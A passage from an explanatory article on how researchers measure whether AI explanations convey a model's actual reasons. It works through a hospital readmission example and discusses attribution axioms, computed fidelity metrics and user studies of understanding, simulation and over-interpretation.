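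The doctors could not tell that from reading them. They rated each explanation for comprehensibility, appropriateness and utility, and the researchers averaged the three ratings into a single quality score. Doctors who gave higher scores tended to trust AI support more at the end of the study, with a correlation of 0.71 (1 would be a perfect match). They also tended to change their diagnoses more often after reading the explanations, with a correlation of 0.57. Since the doctors had already seen the AI's diagnosis by then, the second figure is close to measuring what the 2025 definition describes, although a correlation cannot prove that perceived quality caused the changes.

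The cardiologist had deliberately made 40 per cent of the explanations wrong or not fully relevant to the case. The doctors rated these almost as highly as the correct ones, and the difference was not statistically significant. "Wrong" here means wrong about the patient's heart. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues call accuracy of this kind "information correctness", to distinguish it from correctness about the model. An explanation can be medically accurate and still misdescribe the model.

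Cabitza and colleagues argue that many explanations paint a black box white instead of making it transparent. These explanations describe or support the output, and users may feel they have seen inside the system when they have seen only a second output. The study was small and involved no real patients, but the argument does not depend on its numbers and applies to any explanation that users cannot compare with the model.

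### Reading an explanation and grasping a model

Even a faithful explanation can leave its reader with little idea of how the model works. This is why the 2025 review distinguishes understanding the explanation from understanding the model's behaviour. Twelve of the studies it covers measured more than one kind of understanding. In one of them, an evaluation of a tool called CORONET, users were asked whether a scatterplot of patients was easy to interpret and whether they understood when and why the tool might give a wrong recommendation. A user could easily answer yes to the first question and no to the second.

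In an interview study by Morais and colleagues on cervical cancer diagnosis, which the review cites, most of the medical experts said the charts were easy to interpret, and they could pick out the features with more and less influence. Yet the explanations did not make the model itself clear to them. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot use understanding of the explanation as a proxy for understanding of the model. This one study, with at most 21 participants, shows that people can understand an explanation without understanding the model, but it is weak evidence of how often that happens.

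The readmission example suggests why. The nurse can read "kidney disease +1.0" correctly on a SHAP chart, but the chart leaves out the threshold, so she still has the separate task of inferring what the model would do without the kidney disease.

Sometimes users cannot read the explanation correctly. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, used logistic regression, a simple model that turns a weighted sum into a probability, to estimate whether people earned more than the median income. In a preliminary test, participants did not understand bar charts of the evidence well, so the main experiment added a description in words. Participants had trouble with the format of the explanation even though logistic regression is among the easiest models to inspect.

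### Neighbouring properties

Several other properties in the 2025 review are similar to explanation power. The table compares them with the 2023 sense of the term, using the example of the nurse and the flagged patient.

| Property | What it measures | How it can differ from explanation power |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Whether the causes shown are the ones the model used | The three SHAP numbers are correct, but the nurse cannot make sense of them |
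| Completeness | Whether the explanation includes all the causes the model used | The printout of 1,023 checks omits nothing and is too long to use |
| Understanding the explanation | Whether the user reads the explanation correctly | She reads every bar correctly but does not know what triggered the flag |
| Understanding model behaviour | Whether the user grasps how the model arrives at its outputs | She knows the formula from a training course, and the chart adds nothing |
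| Usefulness | Whether the explanation helps the user achieve a goal | A note about the patient's stairs helps her plan care, but the model never used it |
| Trust | How confident the user is in the system's competence | She trusts the software because it has been right all year |
| Reliance | Whether the user is willing to hand the task to the system | She is busy and accepts every flag without reading the explanation |

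Correctness and completeness are qualities of the explanation, and a researcher with access to the model can check them without asking the nurse anything. They do not guarantee explanation power, but correctness is necessary for it, because users cannot learn the model's reasons from an explanation that cites causes the model did not use. An incomplete explanation can still have explanation power, as when the single sentence about the earlier admission left out two of the three inputs but gave the nurse a decisive reason.

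Usefulness, trust and reliance are less closely related to whether an explanation conveys the model's reasons, because each can be high when the nurse has learned nothing about the model. They are closer to the 2025 definition, but that definition excludes acceptance that comes from trust in the software's record, because the causes in the explanation did not produce it.

### Is it just understanding under another name?

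A sceptic could repeat the objection that the 2023 definition is redundant, because a nurse who reads the explanation correctly and understands how the model produced the flag already knows the model's reasons.

Understanding is a state of the user, while explanation power is a judgement about the causes that the explanation selected. The 2023 framework therefore places explanation power one step before understanding, which it influences. For example, the nurse who took the training course would understand the flag even if the chart beside it showed only "lives alone", but it would be odd to credit the chart for her understanding.

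The apartment experiments also show this. People who never saw the model's workings still understood the model well enough to guess its predictions to some extent, because they had seen its prices for ten apartments. A researcher who tested only the people who saw the workings would have measured their understanding without learning how much of it came from the display.

This reply works, but it doesn't specify whose judgement counts. If explanation power is the user's own opinion of the causes, it is certainly distinct from understanding but may be a poor guide to it, since the cardiologists gave good ratings to explanations that were not based on any model. If explanation power is instead the actual effect of the causes on what the user understands, it fits the wording of the 2023 definition much better. The sceptic is then partly right, because the only way to measure that effect is to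 test understanding with and without the explanation.

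## Can explanation power be computed without asking users?

Explanation power can be only partly computed without asking users. A program with access to the model can check whether the causes in an explanation are the model's reasons, but not whether a user has understood them. Even less can be computed under the 2025 definition, because it depends on whether a person accepts the prediction.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues nevertheless list one computed measure of explanation power, the sensitivity axiom, alongside a questionnaire in their 2023 framework. They suggest that researchers whose participants have little time could compute some properties, including explanation power, and save the questionnaire for others, such as curiosity and understanding.

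### The sensitivity axiom

The axiom comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It applies to methods that give each feature an attribution, a number for how much the feature contributed to the prediction. The contribution is relative to a baseline, which is a comparison input such as an entirely black image. If the input and the baseline differ in one feature, and the model's predictions for them differ, that feature must receive a non-zero attribution. With F for the model, x for the input, x′ for the baseline and aᵢ for the attribution of feature i:

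if xⱼ = x′ⱼ for every j ≠ i, and F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ ≠ 0

A companion axiom covers the opposite mistake: a feature that the model never uses must always receive zero.

In the readmission example, the input could be the patient with all three traits, and the baseline could be the same patient without the earlier admission. The model flags only the first patient, so an explanation method that gave the earlier admission zero credit would break the axiom. If the baseline lacks only kidney disease, the model flags both patients, so the axiom doesn't apply to the flag. But the scores are 6 and 4, so a method that explains the score would have to give kidney disease some credit. A researcher therefore has to state whether the test is about the flag or the score.

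Some well-known methods fail. One of them uses the gradient, which is how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a tiny network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

Suppose a model's output rises from 0 to 1 as its input x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. If the baseline is x = 0 and the input is x = 2, x accounts for the whole difference in output. But the output is flat around x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and gives x no credit.

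Failing the axiom is a serious fault, but the axiom is only a minimum requirement because any non-zero attribution satisfies it. A method could pass by giving the earlier admission 0.01, or even −3, which would wrongly suggest that the admission counted against the flag. The axiom also produces no score for ranking the methods that pass, which include whole families of methods. Sundararajan and colleagues show that a method passes if its attributions always add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline's prediction.

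Two methods can both satisfy the axiom and still give different reasons. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, the baseline is (0, 0) and the input is (1, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 1. Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, adds up the gradients along a straight line from the baseline to the input. The first input is the smaller one all along that line, so it gets all the credit. The Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, changes the inputs one at a time in every possible order. The output rises only once both inputs have changed, and each input changes last in half of the orders, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call it somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other, and the axiom doesn't determine which would teach a user more.

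Written explanations have no attributions, but a similar test exists for them. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) describes a test that inserts words into a model's input. If the prediction changes and the explanation doesn't mention the inserted words, the explanation counts as unfaithful. This too is a minimum requirement, since an explanation could mention the words and still give a confused account of their effect.

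### Necessity, sufficiency and contrastivity

The three qualities that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues expect to raise explanation power say more about the selected causes. Let S be the set of causes that an explanation names for a case x. The definitions can then be written as follows:

- **Necessity:** a cause in S is necessary if F(x) changes when that cause changes and everything else stays the same.
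- **Sufficiency:** S is sufficient if F(y) = F(x) for every possible case y that matches x on all the causes in S.
- **Contrastivity:** S is contrastive against a case y with a different prediction if x and y differ on at least one cause in S.

A set of causes is sufficient exactly when it is contrastive against every case with a different prediction. Contrastivity against a single case is easier, and may be enough for a nurse who only wants to know why the model flagged one patient and not another.

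The readmission model uses only three yes-or-no traits, so all eight possible combinations can be checked. The model flags the three in which the patient had an earlier admission and also has kidney disease, lives alone, or both. For the patient with all three traits, only the earlier admission is necessary for the flag, and it is sufficient only in combination with one of the other two.

The table applies these definitions to three explanations of the same flag. For sufficiency, it shows how many combinations of the unnamed traits would leave the patient flagged. For contrastivity, it shows how many of the five unflagged combinations differ from this patient on a named cause.

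| Explanation | Named causes that are necessary | Combinations that keep the flag | Unflagged combinations that differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Without the earlier admission, there would be no flag" | 1 of 1 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 5 |
| "An earlier admission and kidney disease mean high risk" | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 5 of 5 |
| "High risk because of kidney disease" | 0 of 1 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 5 |

The kidney sentence scores worst in every column. A nurse might well find it plausible and accept the flag, so these measures can detect a fault that her agreement would not reveal.

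They do not show which of the other two is better. The counterfactual gives only a necessary cause, while the rule gives a sufficient set. The rule scores lower on necessity because kidney disease and living alone can substitute for each other. A test that removes one cause at a time will therefore miss such causes.

A rule can also score high when it includes irrelevant conditions. For example, "an earlier admission, kidney disease and brown eyes" would still be sufficient for the prediction, although the model never uses eye colour. The 2023 framework's definition of sufficiency also excludes causes that do not affect the prediction, so a researcher would have to check for these separately.

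More importantly, the scores would stay the same if the software printed the rule as "x₁ = 1 ∧ x₂ = 1 ⇒ ŷ = 1", because the calculation uses only the selected causes, not how they are displayed. The nurse would probably learn nothing from this version, so its explanation power for her would be close to zero.

### Deletion and preservation checks

Nobody can test every combination of feature values for a large model, because even thirty yes-or-no features have more than a billion combinations. Researchers instead use checks that need less computation. In a deletion check, they remove the features that the explanation names as important and see how much the prediction changes. In a preservation check, they keep those features, remove the rest and see whether the prediction holds. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list the deletion check as a measure of necessity and the preservation check as a measure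 of completeness.

A preservation check resembles a test of sufficiency but is easier to pass, because it tries only one setting of the other features. Suppose the hospital starts subtracting 2 points for patients with a carer at home. A patient with an earlier admission, kidney disease and nothing else scores 5 and keeps the flag, so the rule in the table passes the preservation check. But a patient who also has a carer scores 3 and gets no flag, so the rule is no longer sufficient.

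Removing a feature can also be hard. The hospital can set kidney disease to 0, but an image cannot have a missing pixel, so researchers have to replace the pixel with something. In one version of the test, they randomly vary the brightness of the pixels with the highest attributions and measure how far the model's score drops. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the altered images may look unnatural. The score could then drop because the training data contained no similar images, even if the altered pixels had little to do with the original prediction.

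The same could happen with medical records. If a researcher "removes" blood pressure by setting it to zero, the model has to predict an outcome for a patient who could not be alive, and its prediction may reveal little about how it handles real patients. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this less of a concern for linear and logistic models, which are too simple to produce strange interactions when a feature disappears. For deep networks, they could not think of an empirical test that would show whether a bad result came from the altered data, the model or the explanation method, so they turned to axioms.

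Researchers can avoid this problem by also removing the features from the training data and training a new model, so that the test inputs resemble its training data. However, retraining can change the model in ways the researchers do not control, so the result partly reflects a different model from the one that needed explaining.

### The present state of computed metrics

Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) provide the most thorough survey of such measures in *Unifying VXAI*. They screened 866 papers in full and kept 362 that proposed a computed metric or a variant of one. They then merged the more than 400 metrics in these papers into 41 groups.

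The most common target is fidelity, their term for correctness and completeness together, which 18 of the 41 groups measure directly. One of these groups is guided perturbation, in which researchers alter inputs according to the importance the explanation gives them. It has 75 references, while sufficiency has two. The references are papers that proposed a metric, so these counts don't show how often researchers use each one.

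None of the seven qualities in the survey's scheme is explanation power. The two that concern readers are parsimony (the explanation is concise) and plausibility (it matches what people expect). A false explanation can score high on both, as the kidney sentence does. A truthful explanation of a badly trained model may score low on plausibility because the model's reasons are odd. Dembinsky and colleagues make this criticism of metrics that compare an explanation with reasons written by people, because the model may not have used the same reasons.

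They also found that few metrics have a clear threshold for a good explanation. They recommend using several metrics and comparing the results with those of random explanations. Some methods, especially for counterfactuals, also build a metric into the procedure that produces the explanation. A good score on that metric is weak evidence of quality, because the method was designed to achieve it.

Despite these problems, computed metrics allow checks that users cannot make themselves. When an explanation looks strange, a person usually cannot tell whether the model has a strange reason or the explanation method has made a mistake. A program can at least alter the inputs and observe what the model does. If the causes given in the explanation make no difference, the explanation has failed, even if people like it. A good result shows only that the explanation probably contains the model's reasons.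 Dembinsky and colleagues accept that computed scores cannot replace human assessment of whether an explanation is accessible or helpful.

### Do higher scores go with better understanding?

Several studies have compared existing explanation methods to see whether those with better computed scores also help people more. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) ran experiments in which 1,150 participants studied heatmaps of images and then predicted the model's output for new images. The correctness scores were not clearly linked to how well participants predicted, and on some datasets participants predicted worse with better-scoring explanations.

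In *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025) compared three methods of producing heatmaps in a study with 166 participants. Which method came out best depended on whether they used questionnaires, tests of what users could do, or computed metrics. One of the methods was guided backpropagation, which Sundararajan and colleagues had shown to violate the sensitivity axiom.

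*Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out a weakness in these comparisons. Explanation methods also differ in the look and complexity of their heatmaps, so a difference in understanding may have nothing to do with correctness. And people can often work out what an image shows without the heatmap.

Baer and colleagues therefore varied correctness on its own. They showed 200 people line graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, depending on whether one stretch of the line contained an added peak or valley. The rest of the line had random peaks and valleys of similar size, so participants needed a heatmap to find the part that mattered. The researchers shifted the heatmap sideways so that 100, 85, 70 or 55 per cent of the highlighted area covered the right place. Each participant saw only one level. After 20 practice graphs with feedback,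 they predicted the AI's decision for 20 more without feedback. Guessing would get half right.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average share of correct predictions | Participants who described the AI's rule correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People whose heatmaps were 70 or 55 per cent correct did significantly worse than people with fully correct ones, and none of them predicted more than 15 of the 20 decisions. But understanding did not rise steadily with correctness. The researchers found no detectable difference between the 55 and 70 per cent groups, and could rule out a difference of 10 percentage points or more. A developer who improved a method from 55 to 70 per cent could therefore report a much better score without users understanding detectably more.

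The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. The fully correct heatmaps had an estimated advantage of 6.6 points, but the data were compatible with anything from a 14.8-point advantage to a 1.7-point disadvantage. Baer and colleagues think real explanation methods could plausibly differ by about this much, so the experiment does not show whether many of the differences in published rankings matter to users.

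Even heatmaps with a perfect correctness score did not guarantee that participants could predict the AI's decisions. Of the 51 people who saw them, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 decisions correctly, while many others stayed close to chance. The heatmap showed where to look, but participants had to work out for themselves what a peak or valley there meant. When the researchers asked what pattern the AI used, some participants described only the coloured areas, which suggests they did not examine the line underneath.

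Participants' sense of understanding tracked the correctness of the heatmaps less closely than their predictions did. Of those shown fully correct heatmaps, 59 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37 per cent of those shown heatmaps that were only 55 per cent correct, although that group's predictions were little better than chance.

This study is the best evidence so far on the question because the researchers controlled correctness directly. But it used no real model. It also had no group working without a heatmap, so it can't show whether the poor heatmaps were useless or actively misleading. The researchers defined correctness as overlap with a known location, and that location is unknown for most real models, so the percentages cannot be translated into scores on a deletion check.

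### A program in place of the reader

Some researchers try to compute what a reader could do with an explanation by running forward simulation with a program in place of the human participant. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* calls this simulatability, meaning how much an explanation helps a simulator predict the model's output.

Suppose a program treats the causes in an explanation of the readmission model as the whole rule, predicting a flag for every patient who has them and no flag for anyone else. It predicts seven of the eight combinations correctly from the explanation that names only the earlier admission, wrongly flagging the patient who has an earlier admission and nothing else. It also gets seven from the rule about an earlier admission and kidney disease, failing to flag the patient who has an earlier admission and lives alone. It gets five from the kidney sentence,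 the same as if it always predicted "no flag", so that sentence adds nothing.

*Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) uses a more elaborate version, in which an automated evaluator treats the explanation as a hypothesis about the model and uses it to predict the model's behaviour in new situations. The paper separates precision (whether the predictions are right) from generality (how much of the model's behaviour the explanation covers), because an explanation with very little content can easily be precise. The paper also warns that a score such as 0.46 is useful for comparing methods under the same evaluator, but does not mean that 46 per cent of the explanation is true.

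Of all the computed measures, simulation comes closest to the 2023 definition of explanation power, because it tests what someone could learn from the explanation. But the result depends on who receives the explanation. A nurse at the end of a shift may lose track of a rule with ten conditions or confuse their own medical beliefs with the model's reasons, whereas a program can apply the rule without losing track and has no medical beliefs. Before using a simulator's score to estimate what nurses would understand, researchers would have to give nurses the same explanations and prediction task, and check that the explanations that help the program also help them.

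## How do studies test whether users grasp the model's reasons?

Suppose the nurse sees on the SHAP chart that kidney disease contributed 1.0 to the score of the patient with all three traits. Without kidney disease, the patient's score would fall from 6 to 4, which is still enough for a flag, but many readers of the chart would conclude that the flag would disappear. If the nurse made this mistake, she would probably still tell a researcher that she understood the chart. To discover the mistake, the researcher would have to ask her what the model would do without the kidney disease.

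Researchers ask the first kind of question far more often. Of the 82 healthcare studies that Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues reviewed, 33 measured some form of understanding, and 17 of those relied entirely on participants' own reports. Only two used a questionnaire to find out how users thought the model worked. One studied a chatbot that helps patients' relatives understand the causes of cancer, and the other studied a model that explains risk factors for heart disease.

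### Asking users whether they understand

In a self-report study, users rate how much they agree with statements about an explanation. Vilone and Longo (2022), in *A Novel Human-Centred Evaluation Approach and an Argument-Based Method*, designed such a questionnaire and gave it to two groups. One group worked with a decision tree, and the other with a set of arguments that represented a model's reasoning and in which new information could overturn an earlier conclusion. The two groups gave statistically similar ratings.

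This result favors the arguments if ratings reflect understanding, because Vilone and Longo regard decision trees as naturally easy to understand. But the two trees for the readmission model showed that someone can follow a tree correctly and still be wrong about what the flag depended on, so both groups could have given high ratings while misunderstanding the model.

Wanner and colleagues also study users' perceptions in *A social evaluation of the perceived goodness of explainability in machine learning*, because they think research on explainable AI often neglects the human factor. Perceptions are worth studying, but thinking an explanation is good is different from knowing the model's reasons.

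*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such ratings can depend on the person giving them. Ten clinicians at a hospital in Pavia, Italy, looked at predictions of whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital or could go home. Each patient's record came with three explanations: a SHAP chart, a decision tree from a method called AraucanaXAI, and a Bayesian network, a model that shows how probabilities depend on one another. Each clinician assessed 10 of the 50 patients, and two clinicians assessed each patient.

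The clinicians rated every explanation from 1 to 6 on whether it was intuitively understandable and whether it helped them make a proper decision. SHAP scored highest on both and was the overall favourite. The infectious disease specialists preferred it in 72 per cent of their assessments, compared with 44 per cent for the emergency doctors. One emergency doctor liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use.

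Clinicians who saw the same patients also gave different ratings. The researchers measured their agreement with weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. No pair reached 0.4, the threshold for moderate agreement, on any of the three methods. The same chart may have conveyed more to one doctor than to another, which would be a difference in explanation power, or some doctors may rate more generously. The study cannot distinguish these possibilities because it did not test what the doctors had learned about the model.

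Two of the clinicians thought aloud while they worked. They spent an average of 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and more than 30 seconds on each tree. The shorter time on the SHAP charts could mean that they were clear, or that the clinicians did not examine them closely. Across the whole study, clinicians agreed with 86 per cent of the predictions, although the researchers had chosen the cases so that half the predictions were wrong.

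Ratings also depend on what the statement is about. The table compares the Pavia statements with some from two experiments that measured both ratings and performance, reported in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) and *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025).

| Statement | Source | What a user who agrees believes |
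|---|---|---|
| "I find the explanation intuitively understandable" | Bergomi and colleagues | The explanation is easy to read |
| "The explanation helps me take a proper decision about the case at hand" | Bergomi and colleagues | The explanation is useful |
| "The agent's explanations helped me understand the scenarios better" | Shymanski and colleagues | The explanation taught her about the task |
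| "I understand how the AI made this recommendation" | Buçinca and colleagues | She knows the model's reasons |

Only the last statement is about the model's reasons, and it doesn't measure whether the user learned them from the explanation. The third statement belongs to a set of three that Shymanski and colleagues call "explanatory power", but none of the three mentions how the AI reached its answer. Researchers therefore need to read the questions before comparing results, even when questionnaires have similar names.

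### Questions about what an explanation leaves out

A stronger test asks questions that have right answers. Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, did this with 200 people in the United Kingdom, most of whom knew little or nothing about machine learning. The participants saw four explanations of models that predicted whether someone had a high risk of a disease:

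- a bar chart of how important each measurement was to the model overall
- a map of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements changed and the rest stayed the same
- a counterfactual
- the model itself, which was either a decision tree or a weighted formula

For each explanation, participants judged two statements as "true", "false" or "cannot infer". One statement was about information in the explanation. The other was about something the explanation left out, so its correct answer was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart might show that glucose was the most important measurement. Participants could not infer from the chart that a higher body mass index and more insulin would raise the predicted risk, because the bars showed how much each measurement mattered but not whether it raised or lowered the risk.

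People judged the statement about included information correctly 85 per cent of the time for the map, 68 per cent for the bar chart, 53 per cent for the counterfactual and 50 per cent for the model itself. They did worse on the missing information for all four. The best result was 39 per cent, for counterfactuals, and picking one of the three answers at random would get a third right. People who did well on the included information were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

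Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are especially easy to over-interpret. People found counterfactuals harder to read than the map or the bar chart but were better at recognising their limits, which supports this conclusion. The results for the full model don't support it, because people found the model hard to read too but were not significantly better at recognising what it left out.

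Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation included the relevant information, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who did not. But when the explanation left that information out, people who wrongly thought they could infer something were more confident than people who saw that they could not. This second difference was statistically significant for the bar chart and the full model.

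The models were simple enough for the researchers to ensure that every explanation was faithful, so inaccurate explanations cannot have caused the mistakes. Some participants may have avoided "cannot infer" because people expect quiz questions to be answerable. But a nurse may feel the same pressure when a colleague asks her why the software flagged a patient.

This kind of test measures whether someone has understood the explanation, which is only part of what explanation power requires. The SHAP chart for the flagged patient does not show the threshold, so a nurse who has only the chart should answer "cannot infer" if a researcher asks whether the flag would remain without kidney disease. She would get full marks without knowing whether kidney disease was decisive. To measure explanation power, the researcher has to score her answer against the model, and "cannot infer" would then count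 as a failure of the chart rather than of the nurse.

### The feeling of understanding

People often overestimate how well they understand how something works, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. *Human-centric Explanation Facilities*, a doctoral thesis (Chromik, 2021), includes a study Chromik ran with colleagues on whether AI explanations can produce this illusion. Participants saw explanations that divided individual predictions into contributions from different features, as SHAP does. They rated their understanding of the model before and after taking a test of it, and their ratings fell.

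The readmission software could have the same effect. After reading ten SHAP charts, a nurse may feel that she knows how the model works, because every chart made sense. If someone then asks whether the model would flag a patient who has kidney disease and lives alone, she may realise that she had never known how to use the bars to predict a flag.

If people rate their understanding of a model lower after a test, that doesn't prove the second rating is more accurate. A difficult test could discourage people who had understood the model well. Researchers can check which rating is more accurate by comparing both with each person's test score. They should at least report whether people rated themselves before or after the test, since the timing can change the rating.

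People can also underestimate what they have learned. Xuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on an algorithm for university admissions. Showing people how the algorithm worked improved their scores on questions about it but did not make them feel they understood it better. So researchers can't correct self-ratings just by assuming they are all a bit too high.

### Predicting the model's answer

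In forward simulation, participants predict the model's output. They usually first study some cases with the model's predictions and explanations. Their score is the share of new cases where their prediction matches the model's. Some studies also show an explanation beside each new case, as long as it doesn't reveal the model's output.

The main difficulty is that people can predict a model's output without knowing anything about the model. A nurse who has never used the readmission software might assume that any patient with at least two of the three traits is at high risk. She would predict the model's output correctly for seven of the eight possible combinations. She would be wrong only about the patient who has kidney disease and lives alone but has no earlier admission, because the model gives that patient a score of 3.

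If a nurse who had studied the explanations also got seven out of eight, her score wouldn't show that she had learned anything from them. Researchers can measure how well people score with ordinary medical knowledge alone by giving the same test to a group that has seen no explanations. The test should also include many cases in which the model departs from common sense, because these distinguish knowledge of the model from knowledge of medicine.

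Buçinca and colleagues dealt with people's own knowledge differently. They showed 183 participants 24 pictures of meals and asked them to predict whether an AI would judge that fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients. They displayed the true percentage so participants didn't need to know about nutrition. For half of the meals, the explanation was four meals that the AI treated as similar. For the other half, it was a list of the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was simulated and judged 75 per cent of the meals correctly.

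Participants predicted 64 per cent of the AI's decisions correctly with either kind of explanation. They would have got 50 per cent right by guessing, and 75 per cent by ignoring the explanations and assuming that the AI always gave the true answer. The experiment had no group that made predictions without explanations, so the result doesn't show whether the explanations helped.

The researchers mainly wanted to know whether results from this task would carry over to real decisions. In a second experiment, 102 other people judged the fat content of the same meals for themselves. Sixty-five of them received the AI's recommendations with explanations, and the others received recommendations alone or no help. The table compares the two kinds of explanation across both experiments.

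| Result | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions of the AI's decision | 64% | 64% |
| Correct own decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct own decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Participants who preferred it in the prediction task | 62% | 38% |
| Participants who preferred it in the decision task | 37% | 63% |

The prediction task did not reveal that one kind of explanation would be much better at helping people notice the AI's mistakes. Participants' preferences did not reveal this either, since people who made real decisions preferred the ingredient lists but caught fewer errors with them. They also did not report understanding the AI better with one kind of explanation than with the other. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results.

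The researchers suggest that people pay more attention to explanations in the prediction task, because they must study the explanation to predict the AI's answer but can skip it when making a decision. A small follow-up is consistent with this idea. Eleven people did the decision task while thinking aloud, and most of them preferred the similar meals, as people had in the prediction task. The researchers suspect that talking about the explanations made these participants pay more attention to them.

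This is a good reason not to treat forward simulation as a forecast of how well people will decide, but a weaker reason to reject it as a test of understanding. A nurse may work out the model's reasons from a chart in a quiet room but never look at the chart on a busy ward. A high score shows that she can learn the reasons when she tries. To find out whether she learns them at work, researchers would have to test her after she has used the software under normal conditions.

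### What-if questions

In a what-if question, researchers change part of a case and ask the user whether the model's output would change. The answers make it easier to see what the user has misunderstood. The table shows three questions about the patient with all three traits and, for each, a mistaken belief that would produce the wrong answer.

| Would the flag remain... | Correct answer | Belief behind a wrong answer |
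|---|---|---|
| without kidney disease? | Yes, with a score of 4 | Every trait on the chart is necessary |
| without the earlier admission? | No, the score would be 3 | Any two traits are enough |
| without kidney disease or living alone? | No, the score would be 3 | An earlier admission is enough by itself |

A nurse with any one of these beliefs would get exactly one question wrong. Three nurses could therefore each score two out of three while holding different false beliefs about the model. Researchers can't see this difference from total scores, so they should also look at the answers to each question.

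Users can easily guess the answers to yes-or-no questions, and these questions reveal only the misunderstandings the researcher thought to ask about. An open question, such as "How does the software decide whom to flag?", avoids both problems and can show a user's mental model, their own picture of how the system works. But someone has to judge which answers are correct, and a user may be able to apply a rule they can't put into words. Combining open and what-if questions is therefore more informative than using either alone.

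The right standard also depends on what the user needs to know. In *Explainability in Focus*, a report on a seminar at Dagstuhl in Germany, Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025) compare a driver's shallow mental model of a car with a mechanic's deep one. The nurse needs to know what the flag depends on, but not how the developers chose the weights. A test that marked her down for not knowing how they did so would underestimate how much the explanation had helped her.

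### The Information Power task

*How informative is your XAI?* (2025) proposes a way to turn this kind of test into a single score, called Information Power. It measures how many of a task's rules people learn from working with an AI and its explanations. The procedure has three stages:

1. People who know nothing about the task learn it with the help of an AI. They can ask what it would do and why.
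2. They do the task without the AI.
3. They take a test on the rules, including what-if questions about what the AI would do in new situations.

In the paper's example, users run a simulated nuclear power plant and try to produce as much energy as possible while keeping the plant stable. They can take twelve actions, such as moving the control rods or adding water to the steam generator. The AI cannot act or volunteer advice, but it answers questions. If it suggests adding water, it may explain that the water level is at or below 25. The explanation comes from the decision tree the AI uses to choose its actions, so it gives one of the AI's actual reasons.

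The score for one user is:

Information Power = a × Σⱼ γⱼ × (rules learned about feature j ÷ all rules about feature j)

Here a is the AI's accuracy, from 0 to 1. The weight γⱼ reflects how hard the rules about a feature are to learn, and the weights sum to 1. Researchers can weight all features equally or base the weights on how often users ask about each feature. The system's Information Power is the average of all users' scores.

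Suppose the hospital tests the readmission software this way and gives each of the three traits a weight of 1/3. There are two rules about an earlier admission: there is no flag without it, and it is not enough by itself. There is one rule about kidney disease and one about living alone, which is that each is enough in combination with an earlier admission. A nurse learns the first rule about earlier admissions and the rule about kidney disease, but nothing about living alone. If the software is right about 90 per cent of patients, her score is:

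0.9 × (1/3 × 1/2 + 1/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0) = 0.45

If the software were right about only 60 per cent of patients, the same knowledge would score 0.30. Multiplying by accuracy makes sense if the aim is to reward systems that teach people useful things, but it is a disadvantage for measuring explanation power in the 2023 sense. An explanation can convey an inaccurate model's reasons well, and the nurse may need it most when the model is inaccurate. To measure explanation power, researchers should therefore report the share of rules learned before multiplying it by accuracy.

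The task also tests knowledge of the plant along with knowledge of the AI. A user might discover that lowering the safety rods stops the nuclear reactor by trying it, without asking the AI. The paper recommends using beginners and measuring any knowledge they already have, but neither step accounts for what they learn by trial and error. Comparison with a group that could ask the AI what it would do, but not why, would show how much the explanations added.

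So far, Information Power is a proposal with working software and a sample test, and the paper reports no results from participants. The method also requires a system that follows fixed rules and can answer questions, which excludes many decision support systems. One advantage is that researchers must list the model's reasons before they test whether users have learned them.

### Full explanations and empty ones

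Comparing people who saw an explanation with people who didn't can't rule out that the explanation helped simply by giving people something to read and making them think harder. Researchers can test this with a placebic explanation, which looks like an explanation but contains no new information.

Shymanski and colleagues tested this in an experiment on Social Security, the US public pension. Americans can choose when to start their pension, and waiting longer increases the monthly payments. The researchers gave 189 people descriptions of single people and couples, including how long each person would live, and asked them to choose the starting ages that would bring in the most money overall. An online calculator provided the right answers.

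Participants first practised on ten scenarios and saw the best ages after each one. One group saw nothing else. Another also saw empty explanations, such as a statement that starting at 70 would produce the most benefits for this person. The third group saw informative explanations, for example that someone with a long lifespan should wait to get higher monthly payments. All three groups of 63 people then took a test on ten more scenarios without help.

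| What participants saw in practice | Average error in the test |
|---|---|
| The best ages | 2.87 years |
| The best ages and empty explanations | 3.05 years |
| The best ages and informative explanations | 2.52 years |

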